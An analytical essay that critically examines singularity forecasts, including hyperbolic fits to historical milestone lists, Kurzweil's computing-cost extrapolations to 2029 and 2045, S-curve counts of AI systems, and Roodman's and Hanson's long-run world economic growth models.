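Some of the acceleration is surely real. Stone tools changed very little over hundreds of thousands of years, and no choice of milestones would make that period as eventful as the last two centuries. The lists are much weaker evidence that the acceleration follows a hyperbola. Patents aren't picked by hand as the milestones are, though most are far less important than a milestone such as writing. Bellina and colleagues found that the number of US patents has grown roughly exponentially since 1900, which implies no limit date.

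### How far the date moves

Researchers have calculated at least three limit dates from Panov's 20 events. According to Korotayev's *The 21st Century Singularity and Mathematical Modeling of the Planetary History* (2017), Panov got 2004, with each interval about 2.67 times shorter than the last. Bellina and colleagues got 2016, give or take three years, and Korotayev got 2027 in a reanalysis.

The date is this unstable because it depends mostly on the last few events. Moving it by 20 years makes no visible difference to an interval of thousands or millions of years, so the origin of life and the Cambrian explosion can't help determine the date. The last point in Korotayev's fit to Panov's list is the 41-year interval between 1950 and 1991. Multiplying 41 by 1.886 gives 77 years, and 77 years after 1950 is 2027. If Panov had ended his list with an event in 2001 instead, the same calculation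 would give 2046.

Bellina and colleagues got a limit date of 2058, give or take 18 years, for the Modis–Kurzweil list. This seems to be 20 years too late because they counted Modis's dates back from 2020, while he had counted from 2000. Their version therefore puts the internet in 2015. Correcting the starting year gives a limit date of about 2038.

Earlier attempts widen the range of dates. Korotayev mentions that the historian Henry Adams tried a similar calculation in 1909 and got 1921 in one version and 2025 in another. In 2001 Sergey Grinchenko, another Russian researcher, got 1981.

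### A limit in the equation but not in the steps

Bellina and colleagues also asked what process could produce such a curve. They started from the Theory of the Adjacent Possible, developed by the biologist Stuart Kauffman, in which new things come from combining existing ones. Suppose the world contains M elements, such as tools or ideas. In each step, any group of i elements has a chance αⁱ of producing something new, where α is between 0 and 1, so a larger group is less likely to succeed. Adding up the chances for all groups gives an average of (1 + α)ᴹ − 1 new elements per step.

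If the steps become infinitely short, this turns into the smooth equation

dM/dt = νeᵝᴹ,

where ν sets the time scale and β = ln(1 + α). The rate of innovation, ρ = dM/dt, then obeys dρ/dt = βρ². This is the equation for hyperbolic growth, and it has a limit date. The best fits for α were 0.67 for the Modis–Kurzweil list and 0.84 for Panov's.

The step-by-step model has no limit date. M, the number of elements, is finite after any number of steps, so the next step can always be calculated. Bellina and colleagues conclude that the singularity comes from treating a process made of separate steps as if it were continuous. Growth in the step-by-step model is still very fast. With α at 0.67, a world of 10 elements has about 178 after one step and a 40-digit number after two.

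Their conclusion holds only if each step takes a fixed amount of time. They forecast actual milestones with a different version, which moves from one event to the next with progressively shorter waits. They predicted milestones in 2045 and 2065, or 2025 and 2045 with the dating corrected, and argued that the second forecast falls safely beyond the limit date of the smooth equation. But in this version each wait is the previous one divided by 1.513, so the waits add up to a finite total, as they do with 90, 30 and 10. The limit therefore remains, but it moves to about 2103 on their dating or 2083 on Modis's. Whether separate steps remove an asymptote depends on whether a step has a minimum duration, a question Toby Ord has studied for self-improving AI.

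Neither the smooth equation nor the step-by-step model includes outside limits, such as a shortage of resources. Bellina and colleagues regard such limits as the real cause of any change in the trend, so they don't think their models can predict a slowdown.

Oddly, the lists count some outside shocks as milestones. The asteroid that killed the dinosaurs, the fall of Rome and the Second World War are each part of a Modis–Kurzweil milestone. A catastrophe can therefore add an entry to the series and make history seem to speed up.

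## Kurzweil's forecast of 2045 from trends in computing

Kurzweil bases his date for the singularity on the amount of computing that a fixed sum of money buys. Engineers can measure that, so his forecast starts from firmer data than a list of turning points. For more than twenty years he has predicted human-level AI in 2029 and a singularity in 2045, and both dates depend on thresholds he chose.

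### The law of accelerating returns

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) treated technology as an evolutionary process in which people use the best tools of one stage to build the next, so progress speeds up. Success also attracts money, which speeds up progress further.

Any single technology improves along an S-curve and levels off as it nears its physical limits. Kurzweil plotted 49 calculators and computers from the twentieth century by how many calculations per second $1,000 would buy. They spanned five successive technologies: the electromechanical machines that processed the 1890 US census, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Each time one neared its limits, another replaced it and overall growth continued. Kurzweil expected transistors to stop shrinking by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to come next. His law of accelerating returns depends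 on a successor arriving in time, and the main evidence that this will happen is that it happened in each earlier transition.

The combined curve also grew steeper. By Kurzweil's figures, computing per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001.

*The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, the appendix to his 2005 book, derives this from two quantities. V is the computing power that a dollar buys, and W is the world's knowledge of how to build computers. Better knowledge gives better computers, and better computers help people learn faster:

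V = c₁W and dW/dt = c₂V.

Together these give ordinary exponential growth. Kurzweil then added N, the resources that people devote to computing, and assumed that it grows exponentially too, as N = c₃eᶜ⁴ᵗ (with c₄ in the exponent). Learning now depends on N as well as V:

dW/dt = c₂NV = c₁c₂N × W.

The growth rate of W is therefore c₁c₂N, which itself rises exponentially. W grows as a double exponential, which never becomes infinite at a finite date. The acceleration beyond a simple exponential comes entirely from the growth of N, which the model assumes and doesn't explain.

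In the appendix, Kurzweil also tried the hyperbolic equation, dW/dt = W², in which knowledge (W) becomes infinite at a finite date. He set it aside because he found infinite knowledge hard to imagine in a world with finite matter and energy, and because his data matched a double exponential.

### From cheap computing to human-level AI in 2029

To turn the curve into a forecast about intelligence, Kurzweil estimated the computing power of a brain. He multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and by 200 calculations per second per connection, which gives 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second. In 2005 he lowered this estimate to 10¹⁶. With either figure, his curve implied that $1,000 would buy one brain's worth of computing around 2023.

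Kurzweil accepted that hardware alone would not make a computer think. He expected the software to come from reverse-engineering the brain, since the resolution of brain scans and the size of brain databases were doubling about once a year. According to AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015), he concluded that hardware and software would both be ready by the end of the 2020s, and that by 2029 a computer would pass the Turing test by conversing well enough for a judge to take it for a person.

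This was the weak step. AI Impacts notes that the argument never measures software progress in years, so it can't show that the software would be ready when the hardware was. Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, also disputed the claim that understanding of the brain grows exponentially. In *Kurzweil responds* (2011), Kurzweil complained that Allen had cited only the 2001 essay and ignored the arguments in the book.

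### Which quantity crosses which threshold in 2045

Kurzweil based his date on the computing capacity that the world builds in one year. He estimated the capacity of all human brains at 10²⁶ calculations per second, assuming 10 billion brains at 10¹⁶ each. He set the singularity at the point where a year's new machines have a billion times that capacity, or 10³⁵. He assumed that the world would spend $1 trillion a year on computing, which is a billion times $1,000, so each $1,000 would have to buy 10²⁶ calculations per second. Kurzweil wrote that the machine intelligence created in 2045 will be "one billion times more powerful than all human intelligence today".

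The book's main text expects $1,000 to buy that much by the mid-2040s, but its appendix gives 2049. The later date comes from a formula that Kurzweil fitted to twentieth-century machines, where S is the number of calculations per second that $1,000 buys:

log₁₀ S = 6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11.

The same formula shows how far the date moves for other thresholds. The last column instead assumes steady doubling every 18 months. Yearly spending stays at $1 trillion throughout.

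| Threshold | $1,000 must buy | Date from Kurzweil's formula | Shift with steady 18-month doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal to all human brains | 10¹⁷ | 2026 | 45 years earlier |
| A thousandth of Kurzweil's | 10²³ | 2042 | 15 years earlier |
| Kurzweil's | 10²⁶ | 2049 | none |
| Ten times higher | 10²⁷ | 2051 | 5 years later |
| A thousand times higher | 10²⁹ | 2055 | 15 years later |

In Kurzweil's formula, raising the threshold tenfold delays the date by only two years, and raising it a thousandfold delays it by about six. He made the same point about errors in his estimate of the brain's computing power. But the delays are this short only because, in his formula, computing per dollar nearly triples every year by the late 2040s. If it doubled at a steady rate instead, the delays would be more than twice as long.

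The factor of a billion affects the date far more than any error in measuring brains. Without it, the formula gives 2026 instead of 2049. Kurzweil discussed the point when a year's new machines would match all of humanity, which his main text puts in the early 2030s, and decided that this would not yet be a profound enough change. AI Impacts grants that a billion might serve as an upper bound, by which time something disruptive should have happened, but objects that there is no explanation for why the disruption would not come sooner.

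### The date stays while the threshold moves

Computing has not kept up with the formula. In an October 2024 interview transcribed on LifeArchitect's page *Ray Kurzweil*, Kurzweil said Nvidia's B200 chip performs half a trillion calculations per second per dollar. That is 5 × 10¹⁴ calculations per second for $1,000, which the formula gives for 2019. The 2001 essay forecast about 40 times as much for 2023, although inflation accounts for a little of the gap.

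Kurzweil's description of the curve has also changed. In 2001 he stressed that his chart bent upwards even on a logarithmic scale. In an interview about his 2024 book, he told Science Friday that it was "an absolutely straight line", which means ordinary exponential growth. By his count, computing per dollar has risen 75 quadrillion-fold since 1939, or 56 doublings in 85 years, one every 18 months. At that pace, $1,000 would not buy 10²⁶ calculations per second until about 2080. Kurzweil now adds large gains from better software, which his chart doesn't measure and which could bring the date much closer.

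Kurzweil has also changed what he predicts for 2045. Futurism's *Ray Kurzweil claims singularity will happen by 2045* quotes an interview in which he said people would multiply their intelligence a billionfold by merging with machines. By October 2024 he had lowered the figure to a millionfold. He repeated it in a lecture that MIT SHASS's *Ray Kurzweil ’70 reinforces his optimism in tech progress* (2025) describes, and a Hungarian news report, itmania.hu's *2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint* (2026), gave the same figure in September 2026. In January 2026 he told the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis that the next ten years would bring "my definition of singularity", with everyone at least a thousand times more intelligent. TeamDay's *Ray Kurzweil 2029 AGI Prediction* quotes that interview but still gives his date as 2045.

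A rising curve should reach a lower threshold sooner. Kurzweil could reply that the figures aren't comparable, because the 2005 figure was about machines and the later ones are about people who have merged with them. But no one has a scale for measuring a millionfold increase in a person's intelligence, so observers in 2045 would struggle to judge whether he was right.

In March 2025 Kurzweil called 2045 a conservative estimate. He still rejects the idea that a sudden event will trigger the Singularity. When Diamandis asked him in 2024 whether self-improving AI would cause an intelligence explosion, he answered, "No, but it's going to be exponential."

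### Whether wars and depressions left the curve untouched

Kurzweil also claims that shocks such as wars and recessions barely affect the trend. In the March 2025 talk, also transcribed in *Ray Kurzweil*, he said that growth in computing "continues regardless of whether there is war or peace". His 2005 appendix claims that after every recession, including the Great Depression, the economy "snaps back" to where it would have been without one. US output roughly returned to its old path after the Depression, but not after the 2008 financial crisis.

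Kurzweil's chart can't settle the question for computing. It covers almost 17 powers of ten. A five-year standstill would leave every later machine ten times weaker than it would otherwise have been, but it would lower the line by only about a seventeenth of the chart's height. Ordinary differences between good and bad machines could hide a drop that small.

The longer record suggests that the Second World War changed the curve a great deal. Computing improved perhaps tenfold in the century before the war. The sharpest acceleration in the record came around the war, and progress then averaged 55% a year from 1940 to 2001. Governments at war paid for machines to break codes and aim guns. The timing doesn't prove that the war caused the acceleration, but it makes "untouched" a poor description of the curve. Kurzweil's current chart starts in 1939, so it leaves out the slow decades before then.

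Béla Nagy and co-authors reported in 2011 that performance in storing, sending and processing information had grown faster than exponentially over the long run. This supports the upward bend in Kurzweil's original chart. But a slow period followed by a fast one can also look like faster-than-exponential growth, so the acceleration may have been uneven, and shocks may have contributed to it.

A more direct test is whether technologies catch up after a setback. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) modelled the costs of 53 technologies as a random walk with drift. Each year, the logarithm of the cost falls from its previous level by an average amount, the drift, plus or minus a random amount. Under this model, a technology that a war sets back three years stays about three years behind. Farmer and Lafond then made forecasts from past dates using only earlier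 data. The errors spread out much as the model predicted, which is evidence against a general tendency to catch up.

Random surprises also limit how precise a date can be. Suppose a typical surprise equals half a normal year's progress and surprises in different years are unrelated. A forecaster with 40 years of data who looks 40 years ahead, about as far as Kurzweil did in 2005, will typically miss the date by four or five years. Some of that error comes from future surprises and the rest from misjudging the average pace. Looking ten years ahead, the same forecaster will typically miss by less than two years. *Technological Parasitism* (2019) quotes an earlier comparison of forecasting rules, which also found that progress can be forecast, but that doubling the length of the forecast roughly quadrupled the error on a logarithmic scale.

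Costs may fall because producers gain experience, rather than because time passes. Under this explanation, known as Wright's law, costs depend on how many units the industry has made so far. Production usually grows steadily in peacetime, which makes the two explanations hard to separate. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that forecasts from Moore's law and Wright's law usually miss in the same direction and by similar amounts.

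The Second World War made it possible to separate the effects of production experience and the passage of time on costs, because governments suddenly ordered huge quantities of equipment regardless of price. François Lafond, Diana Greenwald and Doyne Farmer used this as a natural experiment and attributed the fall in the cost of US military products about equally to the two factors. If computing works in a similar way, a war that raises demand makes it cheaper sooner, and a slump delays the fall in cost. Kurzweil's trend survived the twentieth century's shocks, which is impressive, but that doesn't show that the shocks had no effect on it.

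### A smooth curve with no special point

Kevin Kelly objected on The Technium that an exponential's take-off always seems to be "just about now", and this applies to Kurzweil's date even if the trend never wavers. Kelly has since added that people recognise a singularity only afterwards. *Immanentizing the Eschaton, Nerd Edition* (Gilman, 2026) recounts a podcast conversation in which he gave the example of language, which reorganised all of human society, though nobody who helped invent it could have announced what was happening.

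Kurzweil had already conceded in 2001 that the curve would have "no discontinuity, no rupture". He placed the break at the point where people can no longer keep up. This gives him a reason to single out one stretch of the curve, but it depends on human limits, which he also expects to change. If people merge with their machines and think faster, they will lose track later.

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, took a position close to Kelly's in his June 2025 essay "The Gentle Singularity". He wrote that the take-off had already started, and that progress is one smooth curve that looks vertical looking ahead and flat looking back. He expected particular abilities in particular years but gave no date for the singularity itself.

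Without a threshold, it is hard to say whether the singularity has happened, and technology leaders describing the same year of progress have given different answers. In July 2026 Altman said, "We are now, like, in the singularity," according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026). *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* (Sanders, 2026) reports that in a podcast released on 6 December he put humanity "on the eve of the singularity". *Welcome to the singularity* (Kahn, 2026) quotes the founders of the payments company Stripe, who told investors that the world had entered it on 1 January 2026. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind told an audience at the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) that in ten years people would realise they had been standing in its "foothills". Kurzweil's billionfold threshold was arbitrary, but it at least made such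 claims possible to disprove.

### S-curves without a guaranteed successor

In *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?*, Jin, Ni and colleagues (2025) used S-curves to reach the opposite conclusion, that the singularity is unlikely in the foreseeable future. They counted notable AI systems from 1950 to 2023 and fitted the running total with the sum of three logistic curves, one for each wave of AI research. The waves grew fastest around 1957, 1993 and 2024. The third is by far the largest, with a ceiling of about 1,665 systems, compared with 63 for the second. They expect the third wave to fade between 2035 and 2040 unless a theoretical breakthrough starts a fourth.

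The sum of logistics accounts for 99.96% of the variation in the count and a single exponential for 94.5%. But Kurzweil also builds his trend from successive S-curves, so a better fit than a single exponential doesn't refute him. The disagreement is over whether the next wave will come in time. Jin and colleagues think it probably will, as new waves did twice before, so their view is closer to Kurzweil's than their conclusion suggests.

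The forecast of a peak is also fragile. The data stop in 2023, just before the supposed midpoint of the third wave. At that stage a logistic curve still looks much like an exponential, and its ceiling is hard to estimate. A formula with a built-in critical date, taken from research on financial bubbles, accounts for 99.95% of the variation in the same count. Its score on a standard measure that penalises extra parameters is almost the same as that of the three logistics, although its average percentage error is larger.

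The study's main limitation is that it counts AI systems rather than measuring their capabilities. As a check, Jin and colleagues fitted the number of AI papers and again found a midpoint around 2024. Neither count would show whether one new model was far more capable than all the others, so the number of notable systems could level off while AI improved faster than ever.

### The record of dated predictions

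People have been giving dates for human-level AI since the 1950s, and most of the dates that have come due were wrong. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), an anonymous website, lists these among others:

| Forecaster | Year made | Prediction | Due |
|---|---|---|---|
| Herbert Simon and Allen Newell | 1958 | A computer becomes world chess champion | 1968 |
| Herbert Simon | 1965 | Machines can do any work a man can do | 1985 |
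| I. J. Good | 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine, more probably than not | 2000 |
| Hans Moravec | 1988 | Computers have humanlike abilities | about 2010 |

The chess prediction came true in 1997, 29 years late. But a site that collects failed predictions can't show how often forecasters succeed. In 2012, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala more systematically studied 95 dated predictions of human-level AI. More than a third placed it 15 to 25 years ahead, whenever they were made. Experts' dates looked much like those of non-experts, and failed predictions looked much like current ones. The study predates the recent progress in AI, so it is now mainly of historical interest, but it explains why people were suspicious of new dates in the 2010s.

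Kurzweil's 2029 date for human-level AI differs from that pattern in that he set it in 1999, 30 years ahead, and has not pushed it back. He recalls that at a Stanford conference held soon afterwards to discuss his forecast, about 80% of the experts agreed that human-level AI would come but expected it to take a century. His date now looks cautious next to some others, including Elon Musk's 2026.

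Kurzweil's general record is less impressive than he says. He told TWiT, a technology podcast network, that 86% of the 147 predictions he made in 1999 about 2009 were right to within a year. Even Metatrends' *Ray Kurzweil, The Man Who Predicted the Future*, a newsletter by his admirer and business partner Diamandis, states that this figure comes from a 2010 report in which Kurzweil graded his own predictions. When Armstrong later asked volunteers to grade Kurzweil's predictions for 2019, they judged more than half wrong.

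Whether the 2029 forecast looks likely at the end of 2026 depends on which version one uses. The 2005 version required a machine that passes the Turing test, and current systems are so fluent that it will probably come true early, if it hasn't already. Kurzweil's current version requires one machine that can match experts in every field. AI has reached that level in parts of mathematics. In October, as Kahn describes, OpenAI released 722 papers by an unreleased model that addressed more than 370 outstanding problems. But "every field" also includes surgery and electrical work, and three years is not long for machines to match experts in all of them. In January, Kurzweil said that people would not be convinced in 2026 but that everyone would be by 2029.

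If AI reaches human level by 2029, as Kurzweil predicted, he will have been right about the importance of cheap computing but mostly wrong about the method. Developers trained neural networks on enormous amounts of text instead of copying the brain from scans, and they spent far more than $1,000 on the computers.

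## World economic growth: random shocks or sudden changes of pace

Gross world product (GWP), the value of everything the world produces in a year, covers every industry, while Kurzweil followed only one. Rough estimates of GWP also go back much further. In 1990 dollars, it grew from about $1.6 billion in 10,000 BCE to $74 trillion in 2019, and nearly all of that growth came in the last two centuries. According to Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*, it seems undisputed that the industrial era has been far shorter and faster than earlier eras. The dispute is over whether growth accelerated continuously or the economy switched to a new, faster kind of growth.

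The researcher David Roodman modelled world economic growth as a continuous acceleration and got an asymptote, with random shocks that make its date uncertain. The economist Robin Hanson modelled growth as a series of sudden changes of pace, and the next one would act as a trigger.

### A growth rate that rises with output

Forecasters commonly expect world growth to settle at 2.5% a year or less this century, as population growth slows and poor countries catch up with rich ones. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, tested that expectation against 12,000 years of history. He ignored conditions specific to the present and examined how the growth rate had tended to change as the economy got bigger.

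Without any randomness, his equation is

growth rate = sY^B + δ,

where Y is GWP and s measures how effectively the world turns output into further growth. The constant δ allows for steady losses, such as forgotten skills. B is the scale effect, which sets how strongly the growth rate rises with output. It was about 1 in the 1960 population equation. As there, any positive value gives a limit date, provided the economy is large enough to outgrow its losses.

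Roodman then added a random shock at every moment:

dY = (sY^(1 + B) + δY)dt + σ√(Y × Y^(1 + B)) dW.

Here dt is a very short interval and dW is a random shock, as likely to be up as down and unrelated to earlier shocks. The constant σ sets the size of the shocks. Roodman chose the square-root term because it gives exact formulas for the probability of every future level of output. Shocks have lasting effects, because an economy that shrinks this year will grow more slowly next year.

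Wars and plagues therefore enter the model as runs of negative random shocks. The model has no separate term for a lasting change in the rules, such as a law that stops a technology.

The first figure in the data is 4 million people multiplied by $400 each, an estimate of bare subsistence income. Later population figures come mainly from a 1978 historical atlas, and output per person mostly from the economic historian Angus Maddison, whose estimates begin in 1 CE. Roodman filled the gaps before 1500 by assuming income per person rose and fell with population. As a result, his series shows income per person falling after the Black Death, although historians think it rose in Europe. He gave the oldest figures about a third the weight of modern ones.

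The fit gives a scale effect of 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, so each doubling of output raises the growth rate by nearly half. Starting from 2019, the median date at which output becomes infinite is 2047, plus or minus 16 years. The chance that it never does is about 1 in 10⁶⁹, because bad luck would have to shrink the economy almost to the level below which losses outweigh growth. That level is a GWP of about $69 million, roughly a millionth of the 2019 figure.

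The date depends on which data Roodman used:

| Data | Scale effect | Median explosion year |
|---|---|---|
| From 10,000 BCE, one figure per decade after 1950 (preferred) | 0.55 | 2047 |
| From 10,000 BCE, yearly figures after 1950 | 0.43 | 2073 |
| From 1 million BCE, one figure per decade after 1950 | 0.63 | 2041 |
| From 1 million BCE, yearly figures after 1950 | 0.52 | 2060 |

Roodman preferred to start in 10,000 BCE because ideas probably spread very differently before people had language. The model also works poorly on the longer record, which starts in 1 million BCE. Fitted to that record with yearly modern figures, it gives a 98% chance that an economy starting at that date never takes off. Either humanity was extremely lucky or the model leaves out a lot, and Roodman thinks the second is surely true.

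### Why growth models tend to explode

An example from Roodman's plain-language account, *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), shows where the acceleration comes from. An economy has one unit each of labour, machinery, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output a year. Over a generation it reinvests enough to add one unit to each input. Doubling labour, machinery and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, to 4. The next generation has four times as much to invest, so each input goes from 2 to 6 and output reaches 36. By the same rule, the generation after that produces 1,764.

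World output has grown 4-fold, then 9-fold, then 49-fold. The standard growth model of the 1950s, by Robert Solow and Trevor Swan, does not produce this acceleration because it assumes that technology improves at a fixed rate however rich the world becomes. Roodman argues that such models produce steady growth only because economists build it into them.

Falling birth rates are a possible objection to the example, since extra output no longer produces extra workers. In a fuller simulation, Roodman let better technology shift parents' spending from more children to more schooling, and output still exploded. But he chose the size of that shift arbitrarily, and it was small. The simulation therefore shows that output can explode despite some fall in fertility, but doesn't establish this for the fall that happened.

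### Why the same shocks once mattered more

When the model starts in 10,000 BCE, the median explosion year is 1527 CE, but chance can shift it by thousands of years. Of the 20 simulated histories Roodman plotted from that starting point, one explodes by 3000 BCE, while others have not exploded by 5000 CE. He imagines that in the early one, somebody invented the wheel a thousand years sooner and other breakthroughs followed.

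In the model, random shocks are nearly as large relative to growth today as they were in ancient times. Over the time output takes to double, they typically leave it about a third above or below its expected level. But under the fitted values, a doubling takes more than 4,000 years in 10,000 BCE and about ten years in 2019, so a shock of the same proportion moves the date by centuries or millennia early on and by a few years now.

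Chance alone would typically put a forecast made in 10,000 BCE off by nearly 3,000 years, and one made in 2019 off by about six years. Each error is between a fifth and a quarter of the time from the forecast to the predicted date, a nearly constant share, as in Li and colleagues' random model.

Roodman's margin of 16 years measures how precisely the data determine the median date, assuming the equation is right. It does not include the effect of future random shocks.

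### What earlier data would have predicted

Roodman also checked whether his model could have predicted later output from earlier data. For each of 14 dates from 1600 to 2019, he fitted the model only to the figures before that date and simulated many paths forward. He then looked at where actual output fell among the simulated paths. If the model were right, these positions would be scattered evenly, with no pattern from one date to the next.

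Output in 1820 was higher than in about 95% of the simulations. The results for 1870 and 1913 were also above the 90% mark, even though those fits already included some industrial growth. The four results from 1990 onwards were all low. One result at the 95% mark could easily be luck, but three high results in a row followed later by four low ones suggest that the model is missing something.

The low results matter more for the date. With Roodman's preferred values, the world economy should have been growing by about 7% a year in 2019, but it grew by about 3%. If the same equation starts from the actual growth rate, the explosion moves to around 2080.

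When Roodman used data only up to 2000, his median date for the explosion was 2031. Adding 19 more years of data made it 16 years later, 2047. The predicted date has therefore receded almost as fast as time has passed, as it would if the economy were growing at a roughly steady rate.

The forecast will be easy to check before 2047. On Roodman's smooth curve to that date, GWP reaches $500 trillion in 2037, nearly seven times its 2019 level. That would require average growth of about 11% a year.

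### What would stop output short of infinity

Roodman doesn't expect infinite output. His equation, like the smooth equation for milestones, treats innovation as continuous, but real inventions come in separate steps and take time to spread. The difference may not matter when the economy grows by 1% a year, but it probably would at 1% an hour. The equation also assumes that people never change how much they consume and invest, and leaves out limits on energy and natural resources.

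The economy could still grow enormously without becoming infinite, and Roodman thinks AI is the most plausible cause of such growth. But growth could also destroy what it depends on. He tested this by giving his simulated economy natural resources that renew slowly and that production uses up.

At first the resources bring the explosion forward by about 1,000 years. But as output takes off, it consumes the resources much faster than they recover, and output then falls to almost nothing. Roodman hopes this version is unrealistic, partly because the simulated people keep depleting their resources at the same rate whatever happens. He concludes that the human economy is unstable and could spike, plunge or do some of both.

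He borrows part of this interpretation from Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette, who fitted similar curves to population, output and financial indices in 2001. They held that singularities do not exist in nature but "foreshadow an important transition or change of regime". They compared the limit date to the critical point of a phase transition, where a material's behaviour changes abruptly.

The idea is sensible, but it makes the date much less useful. If output is slowing early, as population did, the change of regime may already have happened, and the low results since 1990 are consistent with that.

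### Hanson's growth modes

Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, used the same kind of data to describe growth as a few long, steady periods, or growth modes. In each mode the economy doubles at its own regular pace, until a faster mode takes over. His series has 54 figures and goes back two million years. For output he used estimates by the economic historian Brad De Long, with different population figures for the period before 10,000 BCE.

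Simply adding exponentials together needed four of them, including one with a doubling time of 58 years that Hanson found hard to interpret. He preferred to combine three with the formula

(x^a + y^a)^(1/a),

where x and y are the old and new modes. A large value of a makes the switch sharp, and a value close to zero makes it very gradual. His best fit was:

| Mode | Doubling time | When it became the larger part |
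|---|---|---|
| Foraging ("hunting") | 224,000 years | about 2 million BCE |
| Farming | 909 years | about 4900 BCE |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 |

The switch to farming was sharp (*a* = 2.4). Hanson attributes this to farmers and foragers competing for the same land and labour, so that one way of life replaced the other. The switch to industry was slow (*a* = 0.094), perhaps because farming and industry helped each other. Better farming freed workers for factories, and factories made better farm tools.

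Hanson suggested that a new mode might be possible only once the economy reaches a certain size, density or level of technology. It would then start as a small, fast-growing sector inside the old economy. Scientific journals, for instance, have doubled in number about every 15 years since 1750, when the whole economy took around a century to double. The economy later reached a similar pace. This would make the change a trigger whose date depends on the state of the economy, so anything that slowed the economy would also delay the next mode.

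The model has no term for wars or plagues. Hanson noted that its main errors came from fluctuations lasting roughly 500 to 1,500 years, which he left out.

### A date and a speed for the next mode

Hanson estimated the next mode's speed by assuming that it would outpace industry by about as much as earlier modes had outpaced their predecessors. Farming output doubled about 250 times faster than foraging output, and industrial output about 140 times faster than farming output. For a third comparison, he used animal evolution, in which maximum brain size doubled every 34 million years, about 150 times more slowly than the foraging economy. Dividing industry's doubling time of 6.3 years by these factors gives a doubling time of between 1.3 and 2.3 weeks for the next mode.

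Hanson called this "a remarkably precise estimate", but it isn't precise. Only two of the three comparisons are between economies, because the other involves brain size. His simpler model with four exponentials used the same data and gave doubling times from about two and a half weeks to four years. In another version of the paper, he wrote only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a doubling time measured in days.

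The 6.3-year doubling time is itself doubtful, because the world economy has never doubled that quickly. Even in the 1950s and 1960s, doubling took about 14 years. In Hanson's formula, the growth rate at the crossover is the average of the two modes' rates, or almost 6% a year in 2020. The actual rate in the years before the pandemic was about half that.

The date is even less certain, because Hanson had to decide what stays the same from one mode to the next:

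| Assumption | Dates from past economic modes | Date from brain growth |
|---|---|---|
| Three modes, each multiplying world output by a similar factor | 1976, 1996 | 2072 |
| Three modes, each doubling a similar number of times while dominant | 2067, 2075 | 2120 |
| Four exponentials, each multiplying world output by a similar factor | 1963, 2032, 2066 | 2162 |

Three of these dates had passed, or nearly passed, by the time Hanson revised the paper in 2000. The others span 130 years. With so few transitions, a forecaster can't tell which assumption is right, and any of them could fail at the next one. The record also can't establish that there will be another transition, and Hanson acknowledged that the economy might be approaching fundamental limits.

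Hanson tested his models on data that stopped in 1900. The four-exponential model predicted that output would grow 35-fold during the twentieth century, and it grew 37-fold. The three-mode model, which he preferred, predicted only 22-fold growth. Its estimate of the industrial doubling time, 6.4 years, was almost the same as with the full data, but it put the crossover in 2060 instead of 2020. He concluded that his estimates of speed were more reliable than his estimates of timing.

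A switch on this scale would come with little warning. In one of Hanson's examples, the new mode first noticeably affects growth in 2041, when it raises that year's growth rate by 6%, say from 4% to 4.24%. Within six years, the economy grows by a larger factor than it had in the previous two million years.

Hanson's growth modes could also converge on an asymptote. If each mode is more than a hundred times faster than the one before and lasts for a similar number of doublings, each is proportionally shorter, like the 90, 30, 10 series of milestones. If the economy doubled in weeks in one mode, it would double in hours in the next. Hanson thought such an infinite series unreasonable and expected physical limits to end the acceleration within a few decades of the next switch.

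### Guesswork about the ancient world

Both models depend on figures for periods when nobody collected such data. Ben Garfinkel's *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020) reports that one widely used set of population estimates for 10,000 BCE to 400 BCE seems to come from a single speculative paragraph in an older book. The economist Michael Kremer used those estimates in a well-known 1993 paper on accelerating growth.

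Garfinkel found almost no evidence that the Industrial Revolution continued an older hyperbolic trend. The most reliable data sets, some based on radiocarbon dates from archaeological sites, were if anything slightly inconsistent with one. He thought a single change of pace explained the evidence at least as well, and concluded that people have less reason to expect a future growth explosion than they might think.

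The ancient acceleration in Roodman's table depends on an uncertain population estimate for 1 CE. The table lists 4 million people in 10,000 BCE, 168 million in 1 CE and 438 million in 1500. Population therefore doubled about every 1,850 years in the first period and every 1,100 years in the second, an apparent acceleration. If the true figure for 1 CE was 50% higher, at 252 million, the doubling times become about 1,700 and 1,900 years, and the acceleration disappears. Historians' estimates for that date easily allow such an error.

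In a reply to Garfinkel, Paul Christiano accepted that the figures for 1 to 1500 CE were probably too noisy to use. But he pointed out that discarding them also removes evidence against continuous acceleration, since growth in that period was slower than a hyperbola implies. The better data from after 1500 still show a clear acceleration. He also distrusted the radiocarbon evidence because it may be unreliable when people are changing how they live and what they make.

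Hanson assumed that about half a million people were alive around 750,000 BCE, based on a 1984 calculation. Roodman found that the population density and land area in that calculation give 9.65 million. If the larger figure is right, there were more people then than in 10,000 BCE, and Hanson's data no longer show steady growth during the foraging era.

Errors in the ancient data change Roodman's date by only a few years. When he cut the oldest output figures by almost two-thirds, with smaller cuts for later ones, his median date moved from 2047 to 2050. Raising the figures in the same way moved it to 2043. The date depends mostly on the recent figures, but the case for using this kind of curve depends on the older ones.

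### Which reading the surprises favour

Roodman's check favours a change of pace over smooth acceleration with random noise, as he accepted in a comment on Garfinkel's *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* He had wanted to learn whether noise alone could explain the apparent jumps in growth, and wrote that "within the particular structure of my model, the answer was no". He said that growth may be best seen as accelerating in episodes, and gave significant weight to the possibility that those episodes are all in the past.

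The check is weaker evidence for Hanson's model, because Roodman never ran the same test on the growth modes. He did show that his equation fits far better than a single constant growth rate throughout history, but Hanson doesn't propose a single constant rate either.

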